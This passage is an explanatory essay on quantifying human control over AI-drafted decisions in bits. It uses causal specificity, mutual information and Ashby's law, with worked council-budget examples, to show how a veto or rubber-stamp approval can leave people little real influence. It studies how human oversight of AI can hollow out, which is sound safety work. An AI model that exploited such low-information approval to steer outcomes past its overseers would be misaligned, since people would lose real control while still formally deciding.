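# Measuring the difference between veto power and fine-grained steering in human control of AI-prepared decisions

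## What separates approving an option from steering the outcome, and how can it be put in bits?

People can control a decision that an AI system has prepared by accepting or rejecting the finished proposal, or by specifying in detail what it should contain. In everyday use, "human approval" covers both. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, provides a way to express the difference in bits. The method comes from philosophers of causation, who wanted to compare causes that merely permit an effect with causes that select which effect occurs.

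Suppose two town councils must each adopt a budget. In the first town, an AI system writes the whole budget and the council votes yes or no on it once. If the council votes no, last year's budget stays in force. In the second town, the council decides how much to spend on each item, such as roads or libraries, and the AI system only does the arithmetic and writes the text. In both towns, a new budget needs the council's vote to pass. But if an election replaces a majority that cares about libraries with one that cares about roads, the second town's budget changes, while the first town's may not, because both majorities may prefer the same AI proposal to last year's budget.

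The first council holds a veto, meaning it can only accept or reject a prepared option, in this case the draft. If it rejects the draft, the result is a fixed fallback, often the status quo. The second council steers by stating in detail which of many outcomes it wants. Most real bodies sit somewhere between the two because they can amend a line or send a draft back with comments, which is one reason to use a scale rather than just two labels.

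### Why anyone wants a number

Human influence can shrink even while people still formally approve decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this concern to society as a whole. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today because people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human labour and thought. A state that neglects its citizens, for example, damages its own tax base and army. If AI systems take over the labour and thought, that dependence ends, and deliberate influence loses much of its force too. This can happen without anyone seizing power, even if every AI system follows its instructions throughout.

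Their account of government resembles the first town. Democratic processes, they write, "might persist formally but become less meaningful". Politicians would still make the decisions, but they would turn to AI systems for advice on what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law already is. Oversight boards would still meet, and the number of votes held or signatures given would be the same as before.

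The forecast is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for instance, criticizes both this scenario and a related one by Kasirzadeh. But the measurement problem does not depend on whether the forecast is right, since a single council could reasonably want to know how much of its budget it still decides.

The obvious indicators do not distinguish steering from approval. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation, but they leave open how to tell whether AI is usefully extending human abilities or displacing human influence. The council in the second town might use AI on every page of its budget and lose no influence. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes the same point about adoption figures in general. If everyone used AI to write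 all their code, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense. The post contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with a person who makes art by prompting current AI systems, which it likens to curation. A curator chooses among the things that turn up. Hours of AI use would not distinguish someone working this way from an artist who directed the same system stroke by stroke.

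### The switch and the dial

The literature on causation illustrates the difference with a radio playing the news. With the on/off switch off, the listener would hear silence, and with the tuning dial elsewhere, they would hear music or a football match. If the only test of a cause is whether the effect would have been different without it, both the switch and the dial are causes, and the test doesn't distinguish them. But the dial selects among many things to hear, while the switch only controls whether the listener hears the selected one.

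Comparing the two requires a clear idea of what it means to change a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* covers theories that treat causes, roughly, as means of changing their effects. Early versions relied on the notion of a free human action. The entry argues that this is inadequate and turns instead to interventions, which are central to the accounts of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and affects the outcome only through that variable. Turning the dial by hand is an intervention on the dial, unless the same movement also pulls out the plug, which affects the sound separately.

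Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, uses the word "specificity" for what the dial has and the switch largely lacks. He connects it to the philosopher David Lewis's notion of influence and to the ideal of one effect for each cause. His condition, INF, concerns how states of the cause map to states of the effect under interventions. A cause is more specific the better it meets three demands: the same setting leads to the same result each time, not too many settings share a result, and most possible results have a setting that produces them.

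Only the last demand separates the switch from the dial. With the dial fixed, turning the switch on always gives the news and turning it off always gives silence. But the switch can't reach any of the other stations, which are also possible results.

*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) describes the limiting case, in which every intervention on the cause makes the effect certain and no two interventions produce the same effect. Short of that limit, INF gives no way to weigh reliability against the number of distinct effects, because "most" and "not too many" are not quantified. For example, it does not settle whether a dial with forty positions and a loose connection is more specific than a reliable dial with six.

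Woodward examines specificity, stability and proportionality, and a cause can do well on one and badly on another. Stability is the degree to which a causal relation survives changes in background conditions, and proportionality concerns whether the description of the cause contains irrelevant detail. A veto can be extremely stable, because it stops the draft whatever the draft contains, and still have little specificity. A low specificity score therefore doesn't show that a veto is weak or unimportant, since the veto may be what stops a ruinous budget.

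### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory supplies the exchange rate. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. A yes/no question with equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit. Eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, because three yes/no questions that each halve the field are enough to find the right one. Lopsided odds bring the figure down. If the answer is yes nine times in ten, only 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, since a guess of "yes" is usually right, and an answer that is certain in advance has an entropy of zero.

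Conditional entropy, written H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average when one knows X. Suppose a town will adopt one of eight equally likely budgets, numbered one to eight, and a clerk reveals whether the number is odd or even. Four candidates remain, so the conditional entropy is 2 bits. The uncertainty was 3 bits before, and the difference is the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

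The clerk's answer carries 1 bit about the budget. If the clerk is wrong one time in ten, the answer carries only 0.53 bits, because the listener is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether it is right. Mutual information therefore falls both when an answer is coarse and when it is unreliable, and it measures both losses in bits.

Mutual information is also symmetrical, so the budget carries exactly as much information about the clerk's answer as the answer carries about the budget. This is a serious defect in a measure of control, because one thing can control another without being controlled by it.

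### Causal specificity

Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, repair the defect by combining mutual information with interventions. Their measure of how specific a cause C is to an effect E is

I(Ĉ;E) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ)

The hat on the C marks a value set by intervention rather than merely observed. If an experimenter sets the cause at random, H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect for an onlooker who knows this but doesn't know which setting the experimenter chose. H(E|Ĉ) is the uncertainty that remains when the onlooker also knows the setting. The more the setting determines the effect, the larger the difference between the two. The formula's value depends on how probable each setting is, and the examples that follow treat all settings as equally likely unless they give other odds.

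Griffiths and colleagues measured the specificity of coding DNA and other factors in a simple model of transcription, the process by which cells copy stretches of DNA into messenger RNA. The roles of these factors closely parallel those in the radio example. The enzyme that does the copying is one of many things that must be present for a transcript to appear, while the DNA sequence largely determines which transcript appears.

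The same formula applies to a council if C is what the council wants and E is the budget the town ends up with. The council figures here are worked examples, not published results. Four small cases show how the measure behaves.

| What follows when someone sets the council's preference | H(E) | H(E\|Ĉ) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four possible preferences, each followed by a budget of its own | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
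| Four possible preferences but only two budgets, each of which follows two of the preferences | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two possible preferences, each followed by a coin toss between two budgets of its own | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Four possible preferences, and a lottery among four budgets whatever the preference | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The first case is Woodward's ideal of one cause and one effect. In the last, the budgets vary a lot, but none of the variation comes from the council. The middle two cases have the same score for different reasons. In one, each of the council's wishes has a definite result, but the system lumps different wishes together, so a town could raise the score by offering more options. In the other, the system keeps the wishes distinct but chance then blurs the result, so the town would need to improve the execution. The score alone would not show which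 remedy the town needed.

Suppose the radio has eight stations. If the dial is set to the news and an experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide whether the switch is on or off, the result is news or silence, and the switch has a specificity of 1 bit. If the switch is on and the experimenter picks one of the eight stations at random, the dial has a specificity of 3 bits. The switch's specificity can't exceed 1 bit however many stations there are, but each doubling of the number of stations adds 1 bit to the dial's.

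The two figures also depend on each other. If the radio is off, the dial has no effect on the sound and its specificity is zero. If the radio is on only half the time, at random, the dial's specificity falls to 1.5 bits. The same would hold for a council that writes every line of its town's budget if a coin toss decided each year whether the budget took effect. Because the effect of steering depends on the rest of the system, the rest of the system has to stay in its normal state while the experimenter changes the cause.

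### Why agreement is not evidence of control

An example from Simoes and colleagues shows what goes wrong without the interventions. The method that skips them is much easier: record what the council wanted and what the town got over many years, then compute the ordinary mutual information between the two.

An ice-cream shop's daily sales are low, medium or high, depending on the weather and advertising. The weather is warm on half of all days, and the shop advertises on one day in four. Sales are low with neither warm weather nor advertising, medium with one of them, and high with both. The number of people in the street wearing shorts follows the temperature almost perfectly, deviating on one day in 64, but it has no effect on sales.

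In this model, low sales have a probability of 3/8, medium sales 1/2 and high sales 1/8, so the entropy of sales is about 1.41 bits. Counting the shorts reduces this to about 0.85 bits, so the shorts carry about 0.56 bits about sales. Knowing whether the shop advertised still leaves the weather uncertain, and the weather is a fair coin toss with 1 bit of entropy, so advertising carries about 0.41 bits. These figures would mislead a manager who wanted to raise sales, because they rank handing out shorts above advertising.

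If the manager intervenes by making every passer-by wear shorts, the weather doesn't change and neither do sales. The uncertainty about sales stays at 1.41 bits, so the shorts now carry no information about them. If the manager instead decides on the advertising, the uncertainty drops to 1 bit, the same 0.41-bit reduction as when the advertising is only observed.

| Variable | Bits about sales when someone observes it | Bits about sales when someone sets it |
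|---|---|---|
| People in shorts | 0.56 | 0 |
| Advertising | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things move together though neither affects the other. AI-drafted decisions are prone to confounding because the system and the people who approve its work often respond to the same facts. Suppose a town's tax receipts are good or bad with equal probability. The councillors want to spend in good years and save in bad ones. The AI system reads the same receipts and drafts a spending budget in good years and a saving budget in bad ones. The council prefers either budget to the fallback, even in years when it would like the other one more, so it passes every draft. An observer finds that the budget matches the council's wishes every year and computes 1 bit of mutual information, the maximum for two kinds of budget.

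But if someone changed the councillors' preference to saving in a good year, the AI system would still draft a spending budget and the council would still pass it. The causal specificity of the council's preference is therefore zero. The councillors are in the same position as the people in shorts. They might be content with this, and they could not tell from the voting record that their preference made no difference.

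### Where to start counting

Simoes and colleagues calculate their figures using causal information gain, which differs slightly from I(Ĉ;E) in a way that matters when measuring control in bits. Causal information gain is the uncertainty about the outcome when no one intervenes, minus the average uncertainty that remains after an intervention. For I(Ĉ;E) to be a true mutual information, its first term must instead be the uncertainty about the outcome when someone sets the cause at random.

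In the ice-cream shop example, the gain for advertising is 0.41 bits on any schedule of interventions, but its specificity, I(Ĉ;E), depends on the schedule. If a fair coin decides whether the shop advertises, low, medium and high sales have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives 1.5 bits of uncertainty. The weather accounts for 1 bit, so the specificity of advertising is 0.5 bits.

The two quantities can differ by much more than a tenth of a bit. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) prove in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* that the gain can be negative. For example, a council can either keep last year's budget or refer the decision to an arbitrator, who is equally likely to choose last year's budget or a new one. The council refers its budget one year in ten, so a new budget appears in 5% of years and the ordinary uncertainty is only 0.29 bits. If an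 experimenter instead uses a fair coin to decide whether the council refers, the average uncertainty that remains once the choice is known is 0.5 bits. The gain is therefore minus 0.21 bits, which is hard to interpret as an amount of control. The mutual information under the same coin is plus 0.31 bits, a sensible value for a power that changes the outcome only some of the time.

The gain can also be zero for a cause that makes a large difference, as Simoes and colleagues show in their earlier paper. For example, a committee chair's support might get a roads budget passed nine times in ten, and the chair's opposition might defeat it nine times in ten. If the chair always supports the budget, the uncertainty about the result is 0.47 bits both without intervention and after any intervention on the chair's position. The gain is therefore zero, although the likely result would reverse if the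 chair opposed the budget. When a fair coin sets the chair's position, the specificity is 0.53 bits.

A third oddity is that the gain can increase along a chain of causes, whereas one would expect control to weaken or at best hold steady, as ordinary mutual information does. Simoes and colleagues construct a chain in which the first variable yields a gain of half a bit over the second and a full bit over the third. Decisions that AI systems prepare are also chains, running from what people want, to what they ask for or vote for, to what happens. If a measure can increase along such a chain, we could credit people with control they had lost at an earlier step. These oddities are good reasons to take both terms of the formula under intervention, as I(Ĉ;E) does.

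### Which variable to set

The measure applies to any cause, such as the council's vote or the keys a clerk presses, and the result depends heavily on which cause one chooses. A thought experiment in the forum post on disempowerment gives a reason not to choose the keys. An AI system hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining what the buttons do. The specificity is enormous if C is the button, because each button has its own vast and definite effect, but it is zero if C is what the person wants, because someone who wants rain and someone who wants sunshine will both press buttons at random. The post concludes that such a person is not particularly empowered, which matches only the second calculation.

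A reply to the post makes a related point about music. A programming language that manipulates sound waves directly can produce any sound, but it does not empower a composer the way a piano does. The piano adds a learnable mapping from musical intentions to keys. A calculation has to start from the intention, not the keys, to include the quality of that mapping.

To measure human control, then, the natural cause to vary is what people prefer. A preference intervention sets a person's or group's preference to a chosen value, in an experiment or a model, while everything else in the system stays the same. An election that brings in a new majority is only a rough approximation, because new majorities also replace staff and rewrite the instructions to the AI system. The council has many bits of control if different preferences reliably lead to different budgets, and none if the same budget comes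 out every time, however many lines of the budget form it can fill in.

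## How many bits of control do a veto, a menu and free instruction give?

Suppose the town's budget has ten items, each of which can take one of two forms. For instance, the town can repair its bridge or replace it, and open the library on Sundays or keep it closed. Ten such choices make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible budgets. If the council adopts none of them, last year's budget stays in force as the fallback. It predates the ten choices, so it counts as one further result.

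Each preference the council might have has one of the 1,024 budgets as its ideal. An experimenter sets the preference at random, with all 1,024 ideals equally likely, and records which budget the town ends up with. Other intervention distributions would give other figures. For now, the AI system prepares the same drafts whatever the council prefers, and the council always votes according to its preference. The preference therefore determines the result, so the second term in I(Ĉ;E) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ) is zero, and the council's bits equal the entropy of the result. The council figures below are worked examples from this model, not findings about real councils.

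### One draft

The AI system puts up a single draft, and the council approves or rejects it. The approval rate p is the share of preferences under which the council would rather have the draft than the fallback. The town adopts the draft with probability p and keeps last year's budget with probability 1 − p, so the specificity of the council's preference is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

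| Approval rate | Preferences that lead to rejection, out of 1,024 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 512 | 1 |
| 0.9 | about 102 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | about 10 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | about 1 | 0.01 |

A single vote gives at most 1 bit on average, and it gives that much only when preferences split evenly between approval and rejection. At an approval rate of 0.99, a rejection lets an observer narrow the council's ideal from 1,024 candidates to about ten, which is worth 6.6 bits. But only one vote in a hundred is a rejection, and an approval rules out only those ten candidates, which is worth about 0.01 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits per vote.

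The approval rate depends on the fallback as well as the draft. If a veto would bring back last year's budget, and that budget would now close the town's schools, almost every preference leads to approval. The veto then gives fewer bits of control, even though the draft is the same.

The formula needs both terms to distinguish a veto from free instruction. In their earlier paper, Simoes and colleagues define control by how much uncertainty remains about an effect after someone sets the cause, with less uncertainty meaning more control. By that definition, a council with a veto over a known draft and a council that writes every item itself both have complete control, because each council's preference settles the result. They differ only in H(E), which reflects how many different results the council's preference can produce.

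### Menus and further rounds

If the AI system offers k drafts and the council must pick one, there are k possible results and at most log₂ k bits. Each doubling of the menu raises this ceiling by 1 bit, so a menu of four gives up to 2 bits and a menu of 32 up to 5. If the council may also refuse the whole menu, the fallback becomes an extra result and the ceiling rises to log₂(k + 1). The right to refuse matters most for short menus. With a single draft, it is the veto, and it raises the ceiling from 0 bits to 1.

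As with the single vote, a menu gives its maximum number of bits only if the preferences are spread evenly over its options. A menu of four drafts gives 1.36 bits if 70% of the preferences lead to one draft and 10% to each of the other three, and 0 bits if they all lead to the same draft.

The council may instead see up to T drafts in a fixed order, getting the next one only if it rejects the current one. The town ends up with one of the T drafts or the fallback, so the council has at most log₂(T + 1) bits of control, or 2 bits with three drafts. It reaches 2 bits only if the four results are equally likely. For that, the council must approve the first draft under a quarter of the preferences, the second under a third of the rest, and the third under half of those still left.

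Real approval rates are often higher at the start, and when they are, later rounds add little information. If half the preferences that reach each round lead to approval, three rounds give 1.75 bits. If nine in ten do, three rounds give 0.52 bits, which is 0.05 more than a single vote at the same approval rate, because only one in ten preferences reaches the second draft.

This limit still applies to an AI system that learns from rejections if "no" is all it receives. The third draft always follows two rejections, so the system could have chosen it in advance. To get the full 10 bits from bare rejections, a council would need a list of 1,023 drafts and would have to reject everything except its ideal. It would read about 512 drafts on average.

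### Separate votes and free instruction

Now suppose the AI system drafts one complete budget, but the council votes on each of the ten items separately, and rejecting an item switches it to its other form. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible voting patterns, and each leads to a different budget. The council therefore has 10 bits of control, as many as if it could name any of these budgets outright, even though each vote only approves or rejects something the AI system prepared.

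This depends on the council being able to vote on each item separately. If it must vote on them in five pairs, and rejecting a pair switches both items, the maximum is 5 bits. If it must vote on two packages of five, the maximum is 2. Links between the items also reduce the figure. If the council can choose the length of Sunday opening only when the library opens on Sundays, those two items have three possible results instead of four, or at most 1.58 bits instead of 2. A spending limit would restrict even a council that writes the budget itself. If the town can afford the more expensive form of exactly five items, only 252 budgets remain, and free choice among them gives just under 8 bits.

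The ten votes also give 10 bits only because all the ideals are equally likely, which makes each item an even split. If the council's preferences on the items were independent but each item passed nine times in ten, the ten votes would give 4.7 bits. If each passed 99 times in 100, they would give 0.8 bits, less than the 1 bit from a single vote on a draft that is equally likely to pass or fail. A committee that votes on a document line by line and approves nearly every line may therefore have less control than the procedure appears to give it.

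Free instruction gives 10 bits if the council states what it wants on all ten items and the AI system carries out the whole instruction. If the council asks only for a new bridge, Sunday opening and a cheaper bus contract, and the system fills in the other seven items in a standard way, the council has 3 bits, which a menu of eight drafts could also have given it. Even a complete instruction gives only 5.3 bits if the system has a one-in-ten chance of misreading each item, independently of the others.

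The number of possible budgets, 1,024, depends on how finely we choose to describe a budget. Ten more items would bring it to over a million, and free instruction would then give up to 20 bits, while the single vote would still give at most 1.

### Why the response sets the ceiling

All these ceilings follow from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. If X affects Z only through Y, then Z can't carry more information about X than Y does. Here the council's preference affects the budget only through the council's response, R. For any given set of drafts,

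I(Ĉ;E) ≤ I(Ĉ;R) ≤ H(R) ≤ log₂ n

where n is the number of different responses the council can give. The budget carries no more information about the preference than the response does. The response carries no more than its own entropy, and that can't exceed log₂ n. For a single draft n is 2, for three rounds it is 4 (approve the first, second or third draft, or none), and for ten separate votes it is 1,024. The AI system can be as capable as one likes, and it still can't recover a distinction that the response left out.

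The theorem applies only to a true mutual information, so it covers I(Ĉ;E) but not causal information gain. Simoes and colleagues prove in their later paper that the average uncertainty after an intervention is an ordinary conditional entropy, which makes I(Ĉ;E) a true mutual information.

The theorem also assumes that the council's preference affects the budget only through its response. If the AI system reads the minutes of the council's meetings and drafts the budget to match, the budget can carry more bits of information about that preference than the vote does.

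A related limit comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. W. Ross Ashby, one of its founders, set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). By "variety" he meant the number of distinct possibilities, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, which puts it in bits. His subject was regulation, which means keeping something within acceptable limits, such as the temperature of a water bath, while disturbances push it off course. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as

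V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(E) is the variety that remains in the thing one wants to keep steady, V(D) the variety of the disturbances and V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses. K stands for buffering, the variety that disappears without any response.

The law applies to the council if the goal is to keep steady the gap between the budget it wants and the budget it gets. The disturbance is then a change in what the council wants, which has 10 bits of variety. A veto has 1 bit, so without buffering at least 9 bits remain in the gap. However well someone chooses the draft and the fallback, the 1,024 possible preferences will produce at least 512 different gaps, counting a perfect match as one. If nobody in the town could tell the two forms of three items apart, K would be 3, and at least 6 bits would remain.

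Ashby traces such limits to both what a regulator can sense, as when rain covers a driver's windscreen, and what it can do, as when a rudder is stuck. A ballot with only two boxes limits what the council can do. A draft too long or too technical to follow limits what it can sense, so the same ballot gives fewer bits of control. If the preferences split evenly but the council misjudges the draft one time in ten, its single vote gives 0.53 bits instead of 1.

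The maximum number of bits available also differs from the number people use. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) apply Ashby's law to human control and distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. For example, a heating system may be powerful enough to warm a room but have settings that never let it run at full power. They argue that the law concerns effective variety. A council with a single yes-or-no vote has an intrinsic variety of 1 bit, but at an approval rate of 0.99 its effective variety is 0.08 bits.

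### Reasons for a rejection

When the council explains a rejection, it has more than one way to say no, and the next draft can depend on which one it chose. Suppose it can attach one of r different reasons to each rejection. There is one possible first draft, then r possible second drafts, then r² possible third drafts, and so on. Over T rounds, the number of drafts the town might end up with is

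1 + r + r² + … + r^(T−1)

and the fallback adds one more result. With a bare "no", r is 1 and the total is T + 1, as before. With two reasons, such as "too much" and "too little", the total is 2^T, so the ceiling is T bits. Three rounds then give up to 3 bits instead of 2, and ten rounds give up to 10 instead of 3.5.

Ashby's everyday example is the children's game "Hot or Cold?". A blindfolded player searches for a hidden object while another, who can see it, calls out whether the searcher is getting warmer or colder. The searcher's steps are partly random, but the calls always lead to the object eventually. In the council's case, the AI system is the searcher. Two reasons reach their ceiling only if each one cuts the remaining candidates roughly in half, as "too much" does when the dispute is about a single sum of money.

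A written explanation can give the council still more control, because the council can name exactly the budget it wants and, if the AI system complies, get it in the second draft. But only a council that rejects the first draft gets this benefit. Suppose the council approves the first draft under 90% of its preferences and otherwise writes out its ideal in full. Each of about 102 preferences then leads to its own budget, while the other 922 all lead to the first draft. This gives 1.14 bits of control, compared with 0.47 for the vote without reasons. At an approval rate of 99%, it gives 0.11 bits, compared with 0.08. A comment box therefore adds little control where people approve almost everything, even if the AI system follows every comment perfectly, and it adds none where the system ignores the comments.

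A council could get more control from its right to comment by rejecting drafts it finds tolerable. If it rejected everything but its ideal draft, it would have the full 10 bits.

### Setting the vote or setting the preference

So far the experimenter has set the preference while the draft stayed the same. Changing either condition changes the result, sometimes by a large factor. A model in which no draft is more popular than any other helps compare the possibilities.

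Suppose the 1,024 budgets are spaced evenly around a circle. Whichever budget is the council's ideal, the council approves the fraction p of budgets nearest to it. At p = 1/8, for example, it approves the nearest 128. Each draft would therefore win approval under the same fraction of possible ideals. The AI system picks its draft at random, independently of what the council wants.

The experimenter could ignore the preference and set the vote by tossing a coin. The town then gets the draft half the time and the fallback half the time, so the specificity of the vote is 1 bit. This figure depends on the voting procedure, so it would be the same for a council that had never voted no.

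If the experimenter sets the preference and holds the draft fixed, the specificity is h(p), as in the first model. It is the same for every draft on the circle, so averaging over drafts doesn't change it. Simoes and colleagues call this type of average post-intervention mutual information. To compute it, an analyst sets one variable (here, the draft), calculates the ordinary mutual information between two others (the preference and the budget), and averages over the settings.

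If the draft is still random and the onlooker sees only which budget the town ends up with, the specificity of the preference is p·log₂(1/p). With probability p, the town adopts a new budget. The onlooker can then infer that the council's ideal is among the fraction p of budgets nearest the new one, which gives log₂(1/p) bits. When the town keeps last year's budget, the onlooker knows that the council rejected a draft but not which one, so the ideal could be anywhere on the circle and the onlooker gains zero bits.

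| Approval rate | Vote set by a fair coin | Preference set, draft fixed | Preference set, draft random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.375 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

In the two right-hand columns, h(p) measures how much depends on what the council wants when it considers a particular draft, and p·log₂(1/p) measures how far the town's actual budgets reflect those wants over a series of unpredictable drafts. The difference between them, (1 − p)·log₂(1/(1 − p)), is the information in the rejections, which is available only to someone who knows what the council rejected. At p = 1/2 this is half of h(p), so an organisation that keeps approved drafts and deletes rejected ones loses half of the information.

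Keeping only the votes, without the drafts, would be worse. With random drafts on the circle, the chance of approval is p whatever the council prefers, so the votes and any approval rate calculated from them carry no information about that preference.

### Hunting by veto

If the supply of random drafts never runs out, a veto can be enough to reach a desirable one. Ashby describes a machine that regulates in this way, under the heading "Regulation by vetoer". One part receives only a signal of "good" or "bad" about the state of the other. The first part can settle only when the signal is "good", and until then the whole machine keeps moving. The machine seems to search for a desirable state, and it stays there once it has found one.

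A council can do the same by rejecting random drafts until it gets an acceptable one. On the circle, the result is equally likely to be any of the budgets the council approves, so the council's preference has log₂(1/p) bits, and each extra bit doubles the average number of drafts it reads. With p = 1/2 it gets 1 bit after an average of two drafts, and with p = 1/8 it gets 3 bits after an average of eight. A council that accepts only its ideal budget has 10 bits but reads 1,024 drafts on average, about twice as many as it would from a list without repeats. If the council takes the fallback after rejecting three drafts, p = 1/8 gives just under 1 bit.

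Principia Cybernetica Web uses a similar case to argue against a stronger version of Ashby's law, which holds that a regulator always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it copes with a complicated environment. Two responses can therefore be enough when each attempt takes little effort and the regulator can repeat it many times. Repeated attempts are harder for a council, which has to read another budget each time.

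### What more bits cost in attention

Veto and steering are thus the ends of a scale. A council's position on the scale depends on how many drafts it can choose from, how often it can send one back and how many parts it can decide separately. Moving toward steering takes much more work by some of these routes than by others.

| Arrangement | Most bits | What the council has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 1 | Read one draft and compare it with the fallback |
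| Menu of four | 2 | Read and compare four drafts |
| Three rounds, bare rejection | 2 | Read up to three drafts |
| Three rounds, two possible reasons | 3 | Read up to three drafts and judge the direction of each error |
| Menu of 32 | 5 | Read and compare 32 drafts |
| Ten separate votes | 10 | Read one draft and make ten decisions |
| Free instruction | 10 | Work out and state a wish on ten items, then check the result |
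| Menu of all 1,024 budgets | 10 | Read and compare 1,024 drafts |

Menus are an inefficient way to gain control, because the reading grows with the number of drafts while the bits grow only with the logarithm of that number. Going from a menu of four to a menu of 32 means eight times as much reading for 3 more bits. Separate votes take much less work, because the council reads the same single draft as it would for one vote on the whole and makes nine more decisions. Splitting a draft into parts that people can decide independently is therefore usually a better first step in designing an approval process than asking the AI system for more versions.

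The saving is smaller when the parts interact, because the council has to think about combinations. It also depends on the council having a view on every item. If the council has views on four of the ten and approves the rest without reading them, the procedure still allows 10 bits but the council uses at most 4. Free instruction is more demanding, because the council has to know which choices exist before it can state a wish about them, whereas a draft lists them.

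The amount of control also depends on how often people decide. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that measures a room's temperature once a year, which is unlikely to keep the room comfortable however powerful the heating is. A council that votes once a year on ten separate items has up to 10 bits of control a year. A council that approves or rejects one unrelated contract a week has up to 52 bits a year, at most 1 per vote, but it also has to read 52 contracts.

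Counting bits doesn't measure how much effort control takes. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) makes this point about interfaces that turn a person's commands into the actions of a computer or robot. If someone scrambles the keys of a keyboard, each key still types one character, so the same amount of information passes from keypress to screen, but the keyboard is much harder to use. The paper therefore adds a second quantity, the information that the current situation carries about the user's command, on the assumption that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them. The combined score was tested on 540,000 examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing video games. Its average rank correlation with success at the task was 0.43, so it predicted success only partly.

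A bad interface can lead to repetitive commands as well as erratic ones. Reddy and colleagues consider an interface that frustrates its users so much that they give the same command every time. Their commands would be perfectly predictable, so the score also rewards variety. An official who approves every draft because there is no time to read them behaves the same way and would get a combined score of zero.

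## How much does the answer depend on which preferences are assumed?

The figure of 10 bits for free instruction is based on the assumption that all 1,024 ideal budgets are equally likely, which would be true of few real councils. Griffiths and colleagues show in *Measuring Causal Specificity* that the specificity of a cause isn't well defined without a probability distribution over its states. For human control, this is the intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each preference intervention. Simoes and colleagues call such a distribution an "intervention protocol" and include it in their notation, so that anyone who states a figure must also state the protocol behind it.

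### A tie between a switch and a dial

In the transcription model of Griffiths and colleagues, the copying enzyme, polymerase, is either present or absent, and the DNA has one of four sequences. If both polymerase states and all four sequences are equally likely, both causes have a specificity of 1 bit, although one would expect DNA, the dial, to be more specific than polymerase, the switch.

No RNA appears half the time, and each of the four RNA sequences appears one time in eight, so the uncertainty about the RNA is 2 bits. An onlooker who learns only whether polymerase is present still has 2 bits of uncertainty when it is and none when it isn't, which averages to 1 bit. An onlooker who learns only the DNA sequence knows that the matching RNA and no RNA are equally likely, which also leaves 1 bit, so polymerase and the DNA sequence tie.

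The tie disappears as soon as the odds on the polymerase change:

| Probability that polymerase is present | Bits for polymerase | Bits for DNA |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

The chemistry is the same in every row, and only the assumed frequency of polymerase changes. If polymerase is always present, DNA has the full 2 bits of specificity and polymerase has none. If it is usually absent, polymerase (the switch) is more specific than DNA (the dial).

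All four rows follow from one identity. If the switch is on with probability p, independently of the dial, and every dial setting gives a different result, then

H(E) = h(p) + p·H(dial)

where H(dial) is the uncertainty about the dial's setting. To find out what happened, an onlooker first has to learn whether the switch was on, which is worth h(p) bits. The question of which setting the dial had arises only when the switch was on, so on average its answer is worth p·H(dial). The first term is the specificity of the switch and the second is the specificity of the dial.

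The identity also applies to an approver and a drafter who act independently. Suppose an AI system picks one of 1,024 drafts at random and an official approves it with probability 0.9, whatever it contains. Approval then accounts for 0.47 bits of information about the outcome, and drafting accounts for 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 bits, or about 95% of the total. If the approval rate rises to 0.99, the figures become 0.08 and 9.9 bits. The approver would account for more bits than the drafter only if the approval rate were below about one in 377.

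It is unrealistic to assume that an official approves or rejects drafts without regard to content. If the approver instead judges each draft by its distance from an ideal, as in the circle of budgets described earlier, the drafter still has 9.0 bits. The approver's preference accounts for 0.47 bits if the draft is known, but only 0.14 if only the final budget is seen. Adding 9.0 and 0.14 gives 0.33 bits less than the total, because part of the result depends on the combination of draft and preference and can't be learned from either alone. An auditor who divides the bits between a person and an AI system therefore has to say whether the person's share was calculated with the draft known.

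The drafter's 9.0 bits may not reflect anyone's wishes. If the AI system drafts at random, they measure only how much the outcome depends on its random choice. They count as the council's influence if the system follows the council's instructions when drafting.

### Which variation to count

Philosophers of biology have argued about which distribution to use, because many of them want to know whether genes have a special role among the thousands of things a cell needs. Three proposals from that debate can also be applied to preferences.

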